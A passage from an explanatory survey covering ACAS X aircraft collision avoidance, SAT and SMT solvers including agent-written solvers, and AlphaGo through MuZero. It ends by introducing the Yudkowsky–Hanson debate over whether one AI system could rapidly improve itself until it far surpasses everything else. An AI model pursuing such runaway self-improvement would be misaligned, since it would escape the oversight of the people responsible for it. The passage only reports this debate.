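Suppose the intruder may be in either of two positions. In the safer one, the penalty is 0.5 for staying silent and 1.05 for alerting. In the more dangerous one, the penalties are 2 and 1.2. If the dangerous position has a probability of 0.3, the expected penalty is 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 2 = 0.95 for staying silent and 0.7 × 1.05 + 0.3 × 1.2 = 1.095 for alerting, so the system stays silent. If the probability is 0.5, the expected penalties are 1.25 and 1.125, so it alerts. The system switches to alerting when the probability of the dangerous position passes about 0.41, so it can alert even when the intruder is probably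 in the safer position.

QMDP assumes that all uncertainty about position will vanish after the next action, so it ignores the value of any information an action might produce. This would make it a poor way to choose medical tests, which are done to gain information. The flaw probably matters less in collision avoidance, because the sensors keep measuring whether the pilot climbs or descends.

Katz and colleagues describe similar shortcuts for other complications. With several intruders, ACAS X evaluates each one separately and picks the action whose worst result across all intruders is least bad. If both aircraft have a collision avoidance system, one system chooses first and sends the other a message such as "Do not climb". The second system then adds a very large penalty to any climb.

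### What people supplied

Besides choosing states and actions, designers had to specify how pilots behave. Chryssanthacopoulos and Kochenderfer warn in *Collision Avoidance System Optimization with Probabilistic Pilot Response Models* that safety can suffer if the table assumes that pilots always respond the same way. ACAS X instead uses a model in which the pilot has a fixed chance of starting to respond each second. If the chance were one in five, the average delay would be five seconds, but some pilots would respond at once and others much later. This model also simplifies the computation. The chance of responding does not depend on how long the pilot has already delayed, so the state does not need to record the delay.

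To test the table on realistic encounters between aircraft, researchers built a model from nine months of radar records covering much of the continental United States. One Bayesian network, the kind of diagram Pathfinder used for diseases, generates the starting positions and speeds of two aircraft. A second generates their movements from one moment to the next. The networks preserve relationships in the data, such as the tendency of aircraft at higher altitudes to fly faster.

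The penalties were the least objective part. Nobody can measure how many unnecessary alerts are as bad as one collision, yet the table depends on that number. In the earlier example, doubling the penalty for an alert from 1 to 2 would double the risk at which the system alerts, from 1/900 to 1/450.

### Tuning the costs

The designers set the penalties by examining the resulting advice. Kochenderfer and colleagues report that the team ran the table through its test encounters, compared the results with TCAS, and had experts decide what to improve next. The team then modified the logic and ran the tests again. It had completed six rounds by 2012, and Katz and colleagues say the tuning took 15 months.

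Much of this work concerned advice that was safe but unacceptable to pilots or controllers. Pilots may lose trust in a system that sends them through another aircraft's altitude or reverses its instructions without an obvious reason. Controllers have more work when an aircraft leaves its expected path. Some airlines turned off TCAS's resolution advisories during approaches to parallel runways because so many were unwanted.

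One simulated encounter shows the kind of improvement the team wanted. Two aircraft intended to level off 500 feet apart, a normal procedure. TCAS instructed one crew to descend through the other aircraft's altitude, reversed this to a climb two seconds later, and then instructed them to level off. ACAS X issued a single instruction, "Do not descend", which probably matched what the crew already planned to do.

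Test flights with pilots produced further feedback on the alerts. Pilots' and controllers' unions also take part in the committees that write the technical standards. Some of their requirements were hard to express in the original model, so ACAS X adds penalties to its calculations during flight, for example to discourage descents near the ground.

Expected utility theory derives the best action from what someone values. The ACAS X team often worked in the other direction, adjusting the penalties until the resulting actions looked right to experts. This is a reasonable way to design a safety system, but it means the experts supplied much of the judgement about when an alert is appropriate.

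### Results against TCAS

Kochenderfer and colleagues reported in 2012 that ACAS X had 47 percent less collision risk than TCAS in simulation and issued 40 percent fewer alerts. The risk figure compares near mid-air collisions, in which aircraft pass within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. With TCAS, 8.96 percent of the original risk remained, and with ACAS X, 4.80 percent, a reduction of about 46 percent. The paper also gives the improvement as 54 percent, but that appears to be the share of TCAS's risk that remained with ACAS X.

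ACAS X issued 56 percent fewer alerts than TCAS when aircraft were meant to pass 500 feet apart vertically, and 78 percent fewer when they were meant to pass 1,000 feet apart. But it issued 38 percent more alerts on approaches to parallel runways, because the designers had not included these approaches in the model they used to compute the table.

One test set came from radar recordings of more than 100,000 encounters in which TCAS had alerted. Comparing alert counts on this set favours ACAS X, because the set excludes encounters in which only ACAS X would have alerted. The team also tested on encounters from the statistical model and on a set of deliberately difficult cases.

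A later evaluation, *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018), also found that ACAS X improved on TCAS in safety and alert rates, and reversed its advice or made aircraft cross in altitude less often. The researchers used reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards, to search for the most likely ways prototypes of ACAS X could fail.

The developers flight-tested the airliner version in 279 scripted encounters, then in a nine-month evaluation across the United States. The scripted flights helped them check their simulations, and the longer evaluation led to changes in the traffic warnings and the software that tracks other aircraft.

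These flights could not confirm the reduction in collision risk. Katz and colleagues estimate that passenger jets have one mid-air collision in about 650 million flight hours. Jets fly a little over 75 million hours a year worldwide, so this is about one collision every nine years. Even if every airline installed ACAS X, it would take decades of accident records to show whether it had halved the risk. The claim that it is safer than TCAS therefore depends on simulations and on how well their encounter models represent real traffic.

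### The collision over Washington

On January 29, 2025, a regional jet and a US Army helicopter collided near Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport, killing 67 people. The jet's TCAS warned the crew of traffic about 20 seconds before the collision but gave no instruction to climb or descend. TCAS never gives such instructions when an aircraft is descending and less than 900 feet above the ground, a limit its designers accepted to reduce nuisance alerts.

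The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) simulated the same situation with ACAS X. Wagner (2026), in *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342*, reports that the airliner version would have given its traffic warning eight seconds earlier. It would not have told the crew to climb or descend either, because it has the same altitude limits, which are a separate rule that blocks such instructions whatever the table contains. Lowering the limit to 300 feet reduced the simulated risk of a near collision by more than 90 percent.

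Installing a prototype of the helicopter version on the Army helicopter would have reduced the risk by more than half, with no change to the jet's equipment. FlightGlobal's *Collision-avoidance* reports that the prototype would have warned the helicopter's crew 73 seconds before the collision.

### Drones, helicopters and certification

ACAS X is a family of systems. ACAS Xa is for airliners, and ACAS Xo adds modes for special procedures such as parallel approaches. ACAS Xu is for large drones, ACAS sXu for small drones, and ACAS Xr for helicopters.

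Many drones can't climb as fast as an airliner, so the drone versions can also advise turns. *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (2026) describes the horizontal part of ACAS Xu, which needs seven variables, including the distance and direction of the intruder and the speed of each aircraft. This part of the system chooses among five actions: a weak or strong turn to either side, or no advisory. Researchers have also tried changes of speed, which suit aircraft that can hover, but Katz and colleagues report that these help little so close to a possible collision.

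Certification has taken much longer than computing the table. RTCA, a US body that develops aviation standards, accepted ACAS X as the successor to TCAS in September 2018. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issued its standard for ACAS Xa equipment in February 2020, but by September 2023 no manufacturer had applied for certification under it (Maggard 2023, *Collision Avoidance Systems*). Europe has allowed ACAS Xa as an alternative to TCAS since March 2025. The International Federation of Airworthiness says it is now in service and replacing TCAS as airlines renew their electronics, but it is unclear how many aircraft carry it.

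The other versions are at earlier stages. EUROCONTROL's *ACAS Guide* (2025) lists only Xa and Xo as approved for European airspace. New FAA standards for drone equipment, which took effect in February 2026, include radar that can support ACAS Xu. AVweb's *Reliable Robotics Completes Detect-And-Avoid Flight Testing* describes FAA-contracted flights near a California airport that tested a drone system built around ACAS X. ACAS Xr still lacked a finished standard in early 2026. The NTSB has recommended completing that standard and then requiring ACAS Xr on helicopters in the busiest US airspace.

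After the Washington collision, Congress considered several bills on collision avoidance. Reuters' *House Panels to Consider Sweeping Aviation Safety Reforms* (2026) describes a House bill that would require collision avoidance systems on airplanes by the end of 2031. UA.News' *US lawmakers agree to require air traffic data equipment* (2026) reports that lawmakers agreed in principle in November 2026 to require equipment that receives position reports from nearby aircraft, though Congress had not yet passed the law. This equipment can give ACAS X better data, but it is not itself a collision avoidance system.

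### One method and many tables

The Bellman equation is not specific to aircraft. A shop could use it to decide how much stock to order, with stock levels as the states, orders as the actions, and costs for storage and lost sales. *Planning under Uncertainty for Dynamic Collision Avoidance* (Temizer, 2011) proposed this kind of planning for drones as an alternative to writing a new algorithm by hand for each design. For the drone versions of ACAS X, developers kept the method and changed the states, actions and costs, whereas adapting TCAS to small aircraft would have required a costly redesign.

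The finished table is far less flexible than the method used to compute it. In a simplified example from Kochenderfer and colleagues, an aircraft is climbing at 1,500 feet per minute, 200 feet below a level intruder and 20 seconds from a possible collision. The best action is to descend. This entry is of no use outside aviation, and even a drone that descends more slowly may need a different one. To use the method elsewhere, people have to build a new model and compute a new table.

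ACAS X is a substantial achievement in aviation but, like Deep Blue, only weak evidence that a general method for intelligence is near. Its methods, Markov decision processes and dynamic programming, date from the 1950s. The project added faster computers, good radar data and years of expert tuning.

Some techniques for checking ACAS X have proved useful elsewhere. Katz and colleagues report that researchers have since applied adaptive stress testing to self-driving cars and language models. Other researchers compressed the ACAS X table into a neural network, which takes less memory but might give wrong advice in some states. Their network became one of the first test cases for neural network verification, which uses mathematical proof to check a network's behaviour over a whole range of inputs. For example, a verifier can check that the network always advises an upward manoeuvre when both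 aircraft are level and the intruder is below.

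## General-purpose solvers for logic and allocation problems

Engineers and mathematicians have many tasks, such as verifying a neural network, in which they want either one case that meets a list of conditions or a proof that none exists. They often translate the question into a standard formal language and give it to a solver, a program that handles any problem stated in that language. Classical planners are solvers for tasks written in PDDL. Solvers for logical clauses and for linear constraints have a wider range of uses, from checking computer chips to matching kidney donors with patients.

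### Satisfiability and clause learning

In the satisfiability problem, or SAT, each variable is either true or false. A clause joins variables, or their negations, with "or". A SAT solver takes a set of clauses, called a formula, and looks for values that make every clause true.

Programs that install software face problems like this. Suppose a user needs program a or program b, and both require library c. Because of a packaging mistake, c requires library d but also conflicts with it. If each letter means "install this item", the clauses are

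(a or b)

(not a or c)

(not b or c)

(not c or d)

(not c or not d)

The second clause means that if a is true, c must be true. With four variables there are only 16 combinations, so a program could try them all. With 300 variables there are about 2 × 10^90, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe.

Most modern solvers use conflict-driven clause learning. The solver first assigns a value to one variable, such as making a true. It then propagates, which means it looks for clauses with only one way left to be true. The second clause forces c to be true. The fourth then forces d to be true, while the fifth forces it to be false, so the solver reaches a conflict.

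Next the solver works out the cause. The last two clauses can't both hold if c is true, whatever the value of d, so it adds a new clause, "not c". This clause doesn't depend on the decision about a, so the solver jumps back to the point before that decision. With c false, the second clause forces a to be false and the third forces b to be false, which breaks the first clause. The solver has no decisions left to undo, so it has proved that no assignment works after making only one decision.

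An older method, from the early 1960s, would have recorded only that the decision about a had failed. It would then have set a to false, which forces b and c to be true, and run into the same conflict over d. McCarthy complained that chess programs kept rejecting the same moves for the same reasons, and clause learning reduces that kind of repetition in logic. In a large formula, one learned clause can rule out a huge number of combinations, and the solver can jump back over many irrelevant decisions at once.

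Modern solvers can handle formulas with millions of variables, according to *The Case for Automated Hyperspecialization* (Green, Le Goues and Brown, 2026). But even the winner of the main track at the field's annual contest solved only 327 of 400 formulas, with up to 5,000 seconds for each, according to *The Results of SAT Competition 2025* (Codel, Fazekas and colleagues, 2025).

Anyone can check a satisfying assignment by substituting the values into the formula. If a solver answers "unsatisfiable", it has to supply a proof, which usually consists of the clauses it learned, in order. A separate, much simpler program then checks each step. The competition counts a formula as unsolved if the checker runs out of time, even if the solver answered quickly.

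### Checking chips, programs and access policies

Suppose a chip designer has a faster circuit for adding two 64-bit numbers and wants to check that it matches the old one. There are 2^128 possible pairs of inputs, too many to test. The designer can instead write both circuits as clauses and use the solver to find an input on which their outputs differ. A satisfying assignment gives an input that exposes the bug. If the formula is unsatisfiable, the circuits agree on every input.

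Software checkers such as CBMC, which analyzes C programs, determine whether any input can make a program break a rule within a set number of steps, for example by reading past the end of a list. Many such tools use satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solvers, which combine clause learning with procedures for arithmetic, text and other kinds of data.

Amazon's cloud business uses SMT solvers to check access policies, the rules that determine who may read or change a customer's data. *Semantic-based Automated Reasoning for AWS Access Policies using SMT*, by Backes, Bolignano and colleagues, describes Zelkova, which translates these policies into logic. For example, a policy might allow any request from an employee or from the office network. A customer who thinks it admits only employees can ask for an allowed request from someone else. The solver would find one, such as a visitor's request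 from the office network.

People still have to define the question. One example, from *Projective model counting for IP addresses in access control policies* (D'Antoni, Gacek and colleagues, 2024), is "Does this policy allow public access?" Zelkova's definition of "public" includes policies that admit more than a certain number of internet addresses. The developers found this condition hard to state in a form that all of Zelkova's solvers support, because it requires counting.

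Whalen, in *SAT and SMT Solving at Cloud Scale*, says that Amazon runs solvers more than a billion times a day. *How academic collaboration delivers real-world security to Amazon customers* gives about the same figure for a single solver, cvc5. Both are Amazon's own numbers, and they measure how much the company relies on solvers, not how many leaks the solvers prevent. Some queries are quick checks for customers, while others concern code and hardware and are at the limit of what current solvers can do. *Stop Guessing and Start Proving*, a talk by developers who built a simplified version of Zelkova, argued that access policies probably don't need formal guarantees.

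### A 200-terabyte proof

Solvers have also settled questions in pure mathematics. One open problem, for which the mathematician Ronald Graham had offered a prize, asked whether someone could colour every positive whole number red or blue so that no three numbers with a² + b² = c² all have the same colour. To express this in clauses, let x₃ mean that 3 is red, and so on. Since 3² + 4² = 5², the formula needs two clauses for these numbers:

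(x₃ or x₄ or x₅)

(not x₃ or not x₄ or not x₅)

For each Pythagorean triple (whole numbers where a² + b² = c²), one clause in the formula prevents all three numbers from being blue, and another prevents them all from being red. The numbers from 1 to 7,824 can be coloured to satisfy every clause, but adding 7,825 makes the formula unsatisfiable.

Heule, Kullmann and Marek (2016) proved that no colouring works in *Solving and Verifying the boolean Pythagorean Triples problem via Cube-and-Conquer*. One solver split the problem into a very large number of cases by fixing the values of well-chosen variables, and a clause-learning solver then dealt with each case. The computation took about two days on 800 processor cores, or more than four years on one core. The proof filled almost 200 terabytes, and the researchers published a 68-gigabyte certificate from which anyone can reconstruct it.

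Other researchers later repeated the work with a checker they had formally proved correct. *Efficient Certified Resolution Proof Checking* (2016) reports that solving the million cases again took 508 days of processor time, converting the proof to a more detailed format took 871, and checking it took 2,608, about five times as long as solving. Even this check depends on the clauses describing the original problem correctly, which people have to establish themselves.

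The result is a contribution to mathematics, but it depended heavily on researchers, who wrote the problem as clauses and designed special heuristics for splitting it. No one can read the 200-terabyte proof, so it gives mathematicians little idea of why the colouring fails at 7,825.

### Kidney exchange

Many practical problems have plenty of solutions, and the difficulty is finding the best one. Integer programming handles such problems when the user can write the quantity to maximise and the constraints as sums of whole-number variables, each multiplied by a constant.

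A patient with kidney failure may have a relative who is willing to donate a kidney but whose blood or tissue type is incompatible. Kidney exchange programmes look for several such pairs who can help one another. Suppose there are four pairs, and donor 1 can give to patient 2, donor 2 to patients 1 and 3, donor 3 to patients 1 and 4, and donor 4 to patient 3. Three cycles are possible:

| Variable | Cycle | Transplants |
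|---|---|---|
| x | Pairs 1 and 2 swap | 2 |
| y | Donor 1 gives to patient 2, donor 2 to patient 3, and donor 3 to patient 1 | 3 |
| z | Pairs 3 and 4 swap | 2 |

Each variable is 1 if the programme uses that cycle and 0 if it doesn't. A donor can give only one kidney, so cycles that share a pair can't both go ahead. The solver has to maximise

2x + 3y + 2z

subject to x + y ≤ 1 and y + z ≤ 1. A coordinator who always picked the largest cycle would choose y and arrange three transplants, leaving pair 4 with nobody. The best answer is x = 1, y = 0, z = 1, which gives four.

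An integer programming solver first lets the variables take fractional values, such as half a cycle. This relaxed problem is much easier to solve, and its best total is an upper limit on the true one. Here the limit is 4, so no solution can improve on one with four transplants. If the limit is higher than the best total found so far, the solver picks a variable, sets it to 0 in one case and 1 in another, and calculates a new limit for each. It discards any case that can't beat the best solution found. Designers of A* heuristics also drop constraints to get a reliable bound.

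Programmes usually limit cycles to two or three pairs because hospitals try to carry out all the operations in a cycle at the same time, so that no donor can withdraw after their relative has received a kidney. In 2007 David Abraham, Avrim Blum and Tuomas Sandholm at Carnegie Mellon University proved that finding the best set of cycles with a limit of three is NP-hard, which means that no known method is fast in every case. The number of cycles is also a problem, since 10,000 pairs would form more than 300 million three-way cycles if any donor had a one in ten chance of suiting any patient. The researchers' program started with a few cycles and added others only if they could improve the answer, which made a national exchange practical.

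Kidney exchanges account for roughly a thousand transplants a year in the United States. The solver is only partly responsible, since hospitals have to share patient data and organise the operations. A late blood test can still rule out a match. Doctors and officials must also decide what the solver should maximise. They may give extra weight to children, or to patients whose immune systems reject most donors, and the solver cannot determine whether those weights are fair.

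### General over a class of problems

Stephen Cook proved in 1971 that every problem in the class NP can be translated efficiently into clauses, which makes SAT solvers general in a precise sense. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which someone can check a proposed solution quickly, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. For example, NP includes the problem of whether a kidney programme can arrange at least 50 transplants, because anyone can check a proposed list of cycles. Since all NP problems translate into clauses, a fast method for all SAT formulas would also be a fast method for many problems in scheduling, packing and design.

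Most computer scientists think that no such method exists. In the worst case, all known methods take time that grows exponentially with the number of variables. Solvers do well in practice because formulas from real problems tend to have a structure that they can exploit. On formulas that lack it, extra hardware is of limited help. SAtRes' *Our FLoC 2026* (2026), a report by a German research group whose solver won the parallel track, gives these results for the 2026 competition:

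| Track | Time limit per formula (seconds) | Formulas the winner solved |
|---|---|---|
| One core | 5,000 | 276 |
| 32 cores | 1,000 | 300 |
| 800 cores | 200 | 301 |

The 800-core solver could use 32 times as much processor time per formula as the one-core solver, but it solved only 25 more.

Clause learning can also be slow on formulas made up of statements that an odd or even number of certain variables must be true. A clause-learning solver may need an exponentially long proof for these formulas, while the ordinary method for solving simultaneous equations handles them quickly.

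A person usually has to translate the problem into clauses, and the choice of translation can greatly affect how long the solver takes. For example, one way to state that at most one of 1,000 variables is true is to write a clause for every pair, which takes 499,500 clauses. Other translations use far fewer clauses by introducing extra variables, and researchers study how to choose among them.

*Model-free, Model-based, and General Intelligence* (Geffner, 2018) contrasts solvers with learners, which derive their behaviour from data or experience. A solver can take on any problem that fits its type of model without training, but it has to work out each answer. A learner can answer quickly once trained, but it can handle a new problem only if it has experience with related ones. Geffner's example is a planner called IW(1), which did about as well on Atari video games as DQN, a neural network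 that learned to play them. IW(1) needed no training but took about half a second per move, whereas DQN trained for a long time and then reacted almost at once.

He compares learners to people's fast, intuitive thinking and solvers to their slow, deliberate thinking, and argues that robust general systems will need both. His main reservation about solvers is that they need models, and suitable models were still very difficult to learn from raw experience. The contrast has weakened since 2018 because language models have trained on text about so many subjects that they can attempt problems nobody has formalised. It is also hard to tell which problems are new to them.

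Geffner's distinction helps explain why the success of solvers is only moderate evidence that a general method for intelligence is near. Clause learning transferred from circuits to mathematics without anyone redesigning it, which is much more than Deep Blue's evaluation function could do. But in every case so far, a person first decided what mattered about a messy situation and expressed it in the solver's language. A generally intelligent program, meaning one that can cope with unfamiliar tasks, would also have to formulate the problem itself.

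### Language models that improve solvers

Language models can now do much of the programming that goes into solvers. *AutoSAT* used a language model to rewrite selected heuristics in a clause-learning solver. The resulting solver beat the older MiniSat on 12 of 19 sets of problems, and the much stronger Kissat on 4. AE-Kissat-MAB, which won the main track of the 2025 competition, also came from a project that used a language model to improve existing code.

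Yu, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomous Code Evolution Meets NP-Completeness*, went further with SATLUTION, a system in which language models edit a solver's entire code base. It started with five 2024 solvers and made 70 rounds of changes, testing them on the 2024 competition's formulas. Its best version solved 347 of the 2025 formulas, which it had not used, compared with 334 for AE-Kissat-MAB and 331 for the runner-up. The researchers ran this comparison themselves, and SATLUTION doesn't appear in the official results. They describe the 2025 winners as human-designed, which is misleading given how AE-Kissat-MAB's developers worked.

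SATLUTION also depended on human-written rules for sound solver design and on checks that rejected any version that produced a wrong answer or invalid proof. In an early 20-round trial without those rules, 7 rounds failed and 8 made the solver significantly worse.

Green and colleagues asked a coding agent based on GPT-5.6 Sol to write specialized solvers from scratch, one for each of 189 families of formulas. The families came from an existing database that groups 31,809 formulas from past competitions by origin. The agent saw 80 percent of each family's formulas, and the researchers tested its solvers on the rest. They scored each solver by its average running time, counting an unsolved formula as twice the time limit. They compared each specialized solver with whichever of four recent competition winners had done best on that family's training formulas.

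The specialists did better on 121 of the 189 families. On average their scores were 12 times better, or 5 times better when the time to check the answers was included. One specialist recognised formulas about placing rooks on a chessboard and proved them unsatisfiable by showing that there were more rooks than rows. Green and colleagues found that the specialists combined algorithms from the literature and used no new ones. The language model's training data presumably included those algorithms.

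Each attempt at writing a specialist cost $37 on average, but the fivefold figure uses the best of three attempts for each family, so about $110 per specialist is a fairer estimate. The specialists were also narrow. Most would not run on formulas from other families, and one did about 10,000 times worse than the general solver because its test set included a scrambled formula unlike any it had trained on. When installed in five real systems, the specialists beat the existing tools on new problems in only two. Some of the existing tools had advantages the specialists lacked, such as reusing work between queries or skipping proofs.

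Green and colleagues also say that a general solver built from more than a hundred early specialists won the SAT track of the 2026 competition, apparently the ranking for satisfiable formulas. A different solver won the main track overall. According to SAT Competition's *Competition Tracks*, the organisers created separate categories that year for solvers that AI had written or tuned, and barred these solvers from the regular prizes.

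Similar work on SMT solvers has done well on limited ranges of problems. In *LLM2SMT* (2026), a coding agent wrote a solver from scratch that solved nearly as many problems as the established solvers z3 and cvc5, though only for one theory. Getting it to produce valid proofs took a lot of human guidance. *Vibe-Coded and Tuned* (2026) reports that, in the developers' own tests, another agent-written solver beat the winner of the linear arithmetic category in the 2026 SMT competition. The developers acknowledge that the agent may have drawn on existing solvers' code in its training data. In *Agent-Guided Configuration Tuning for SMT Solvers* (2026), agents improved cvc5 in several categories just by changing its settings. *A Survey on LLM-Integrated Hardware Design Verification* (2026) warns that solvers tuned in these ways may fit the test problems too closely and lose generality.

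This work is more informative about coding agents than about solvers. One general-purpose model wrote solvers for 189 families of problems with little human help on each, which is better evidence of a general method than any single solver. But the task was unusually favourable, because SAT has decades of published research, a clear measure of speed, and answers that a small program can check, while many tasks have none of these.

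### Language models that translate problems

Language models can also do some of the translation. In 2023, Logic-LM used one to turn written reasoning puzzles into a formal language, then passed them to a solver. Across five test sets, it was on average 18.4 percent more accurate than the same model reasoning step by step. Models have since become much better at reasoning unaided, so the gain may be smaller now. *Extracting Problem Structure with LLMs for Optimized SAT Local Search* (Schidler and Szeider, 2025) uses language models to identify the structure of a problem, which helps give the solver a good starting point.

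Amazon sells a related service, Automated Reasoning checks, which uses cvc5 to test written content against an organisation's policies. If a policy says that employees qualify for parental leave after one year, a system like this could catch a chatbot wrongly telling someone hired six months ago that they qualify. But someone still has to confirm that the policy was translated correctly into formal logic. If the translation leaves out an exception for adoptive parents, the solver can prove that a wrong answer follows from the rules it was given.

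## Go: AlphaGo, AlphaZero and the dispute over what they showed

Some knowledge is hard to turn into rules. Strong Go players can often see at a glance which side is ahead, but for decades nobody could write down how they do it. Players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 points. A player captures stones by occupying every empty point next to them, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. All stones are alike, so a program can't start judging a position by adding up the value of the pieces, as chess programs do. A player also often has a couple of hundred legal moves. *Learning to Play* (2026) says that no scientist found successful heuristics for Go, so programs had to learn the knowledge instead.

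AlphaGo, from the Google-owned laboratory DeepMind, learned to play Go from games. It beat the European champion, Fan Hui, in October 2015. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, by four games to one. Later versions needed less and less human input, and one of them started an argument in October 2017 about what such programs imply for the future of AI.

### Monte Carlo tree search

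Alpha-beta search works well only with a good evaluation function, which Go lacked. In 2006 researchers introduced Monte Carlo tree search, a different method for the game. To judge a position, a program played it out to the end many times with partly random moves and counted how often each side won. It ran more of these playouts for the moves that had done best so far. Programs using this method reached strong amateur level.

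In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues describe AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 version that replaced the playouts with a neural network. The network takes a position and returns a probability for each move and an estimate of the result, from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win.

The search consists of many simulations. Each one starts at the current position and follows moves through positions the program has already examined until it reaches a new one. The network evaluates the new position, and the program includes that value in the average for every move along the path. In each position s, the simulation follows the move a with the highest value of

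Q(s, a) + c × P(s, a) × √(total visits) / (1 + N(s, a))

Q is the move's average value so far, P is the probability the network first gave it, and N is the number of simulations that have tried it. The total counts visits to all moves from s, and c is a constant. The second term is a bonus for moves that have a high initial probability but that the search has rarely tried.

Suppose c is 1 and the search has made 16 visits to three possible moves:

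| Move | N | Q | P | Bonus | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 11 | 0.20 | 0.6 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| B | 4 | 0.18 | 0.3 | 0.24 | 0.42 |
| C | 1 | −0.10 | 0.1 | 0.20 | 0.10 |

The next simulation follows B, even though A has the better average. If it leads to a position worth −0.32 to the player, B's average falls to (4 × 0.18 − 0.32) / 5 = 0.08. All three bonuses are now about 0.21, so the simulation after that follows A. When the simulations run out, the program plays the move it has visited most.

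### Self-play

The visit counts are usually a better guide than the network's own probabilities, because the search has looked at what happens after each move. AlphaGo Zero's training makes use of this difference. The program plays both sides of a game, running 1,600 simulations for each move. For every position it stores π, the share of visits that each move received, and z, the final result for the player whose turn it was. Training then adjusts the network's weights to reduce

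(z − v)² − Σ π(a) × log p(a)

where v is the network's estimate of the result and p(a) its probability for move a. The full formula also has a small penalty for large weights.

Suppose the search in the example ends with 1,200 visits to A, 320 to B and 80 to C. The targets are then 0.75, 0.20 and 0.05, while the network's original probabilities were 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Moving the probabilities all the way to the targets would lower the second term from 0.74 to 0.69. If the network estimated the result at 0.2 and the player lost, the first term is (−1 − 0.2)² = 1.44, and training lowers the estimate. The adjusted network makes the next search stronger, which produces better targets.

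The network's weights start out random, so the first games are nearly random too. But the rules still determine who won each one, and the network can be trained on those results.

After training, the network had an Elo rating of 3,055 when it played its most probable move without search, close to the 3,144 of the version that beat Fan Hui. With search, its rating was 5,185.

### From AlphaGo to MuZero

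Each new program removed something that people had supplied to the one before:

| Program | What it no longer needed |
|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero (2017) | Human games and hand-designed inputs |
| AlphaZero (2017) | Adjustments specific to Go |
| MuZero (2019) | The rules of the game during search |

One network in the original AlphaGo learned to predict human experts' moves and then improved through self-play. A second network estimated who would win. The program also used playouts and hand-designed descriptions of the position. The version that beat Lee ran on 48 TPUs, Google's chips for neural networks.

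AlphaGo Zero trained for three days on 4.9 million games against itself. Running on 4 TPUs, it then won all 100 games against the version that had defeated Lee. DeepMind also trained a larger network for 40 days on 29 million games, and it beat AlphaGo Master 89 games to 11. Master had won all 60 of its online games against top professionals. It used the same algorithm as AlphaGo Zero but was also trained on human games and given hand-designed inputs.

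The improvement came partly from changes to the network's design, not only from doing without human games. Silver and colleagues found that a newer type of network added over 600 Elo points, and that combining the two networks into one added about 600 more. To test the value of human games more directly, they trained a network of the same design on them. It predicted professionals' moves better than AlphaGo Zero's network did, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within 24 hours of starting to train.

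AlphaGo Zero still used the fact that a Go position is equivalent to its rotations and reflections, which isn't true of chess. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, removed this and used the same settings for Go, chess and shogi, except for the amount of random noise that encouraged the program to try new moves. They trained a separate network for each game, so the one that played chess could not play Go. AlphaZero then played 100 games against a strong program in each:

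| Game | Opponent | Won | Drawn | Lost | Training time (hours) | Training games (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Stockfish 8 | 28 | 72 | 0 | 9 | 44 |
| Shogi | Elmo | 90 | 2 | 8 | 12 | 24 |
| Go | AlphaGo Zero, three-day version | 60 | 0 | 40 | 34 | 21 |

These training times are short because 5,000 TPUs generated the games while 64 newer ones trained the network. For Go, 34 hours on 5,000 chips is 170,000 chip-hours, or about 19 years on a single chip. DeepMind did not say how much this cost.

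In chess, AlphaZero examined about 80,000 positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million. Silver and colleagues suggest that averaging evaluations suits a neural network better than minimax. Minimax can carry one large evaluation error up to the current position, while an average over many positions tends to cancel errors out.

*Learning to Play* credits AlphaZero as the first program to show that a general approach could also be strong. Earlier general game-playing programs could play many games given their rules, but comparatively weakly. "General" has a limited meaning here, since all three of AlphaZero's games are two-player board games in which both players can see the full state of the game.

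AlphaZero used the rules to work out which position follows each move it considered. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) introduced MuZero, which uses a learned model instead. MuZero turns the current position or screen into a list of numbers, then predicts how those numbers change after each possible move. The numbers don't have to describe the board, because training adjusts them only to predict good moves, the final result and any points scored along the way.

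MuZero slightly exceeded AlphaZero at Go and matched it at chess and shogi. It also set a record across 57 Atari video games, where its median score was about 20 times that of a human tester. It beat the previous best program, which did no planning, in 42 of the 57. But search helped much less on Atari than in Go. Scores stopped improving at around 100 simulations per move, and MuZero played well even with one. Schrittwieser and colleagues think the learned model may be less accurate for Atari games.

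### What people still had to supply

All these programs needed a score. The rules of Go determine who won, and an Atari game counts points, but the scientists who planned the Mars rovers' daily activities had no such score.

They also needed to be able to practise many times without doing harm. AlphaZero played about 170 games of Go a second during training, and losing hurt no one. MuZero learned its own model, but it did so by playing the real game. A version designed to use less experience still needed 200 million frames for each Atari game, or about 39 days of continuous play at 60 frames a second. This kind of practice isn't possible in surgery, where a surgeon can't operate on millions of patients to find out which decisions work.

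People also fixed the list of possible moves, which had 362 entries for Go (including passing), 4,672 for chess, 11,259 for shogi and 18 for Atari games. Even MuZero was given the legal moves in the actual position, though not in the positions it simulated. None of the programs dealt directly with games like poker, where players hide their cards.

AlphaZero is better evidence of a general method than Deep Blue was, because moving it from Go to shogi required a description of the board and rules instead of years of work on an evaluation function. But both games are unusually favourable tasks, with a clear score, a fixed list of moves and practice games that are easy to generate. A method that works on such tasks could well exist even if a general method for intelligence were far off, so AlphaZero's success only moderately raises the odds that one is close.

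### The exchange between Yudkowsky and Hanson

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thought AlphaGo Zero was stronger evidence than that. He and the economist Robin Hanson had been debating since 2008 whether one AI system might rapidly improve itself until it far surpassed everything else, an outcome they called "FOOM". *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a later review of the debate, quotes Yudkowsky as expecting this to take weeks or hours. Hanson expected growth to come from many systems and companies building on one another's work.

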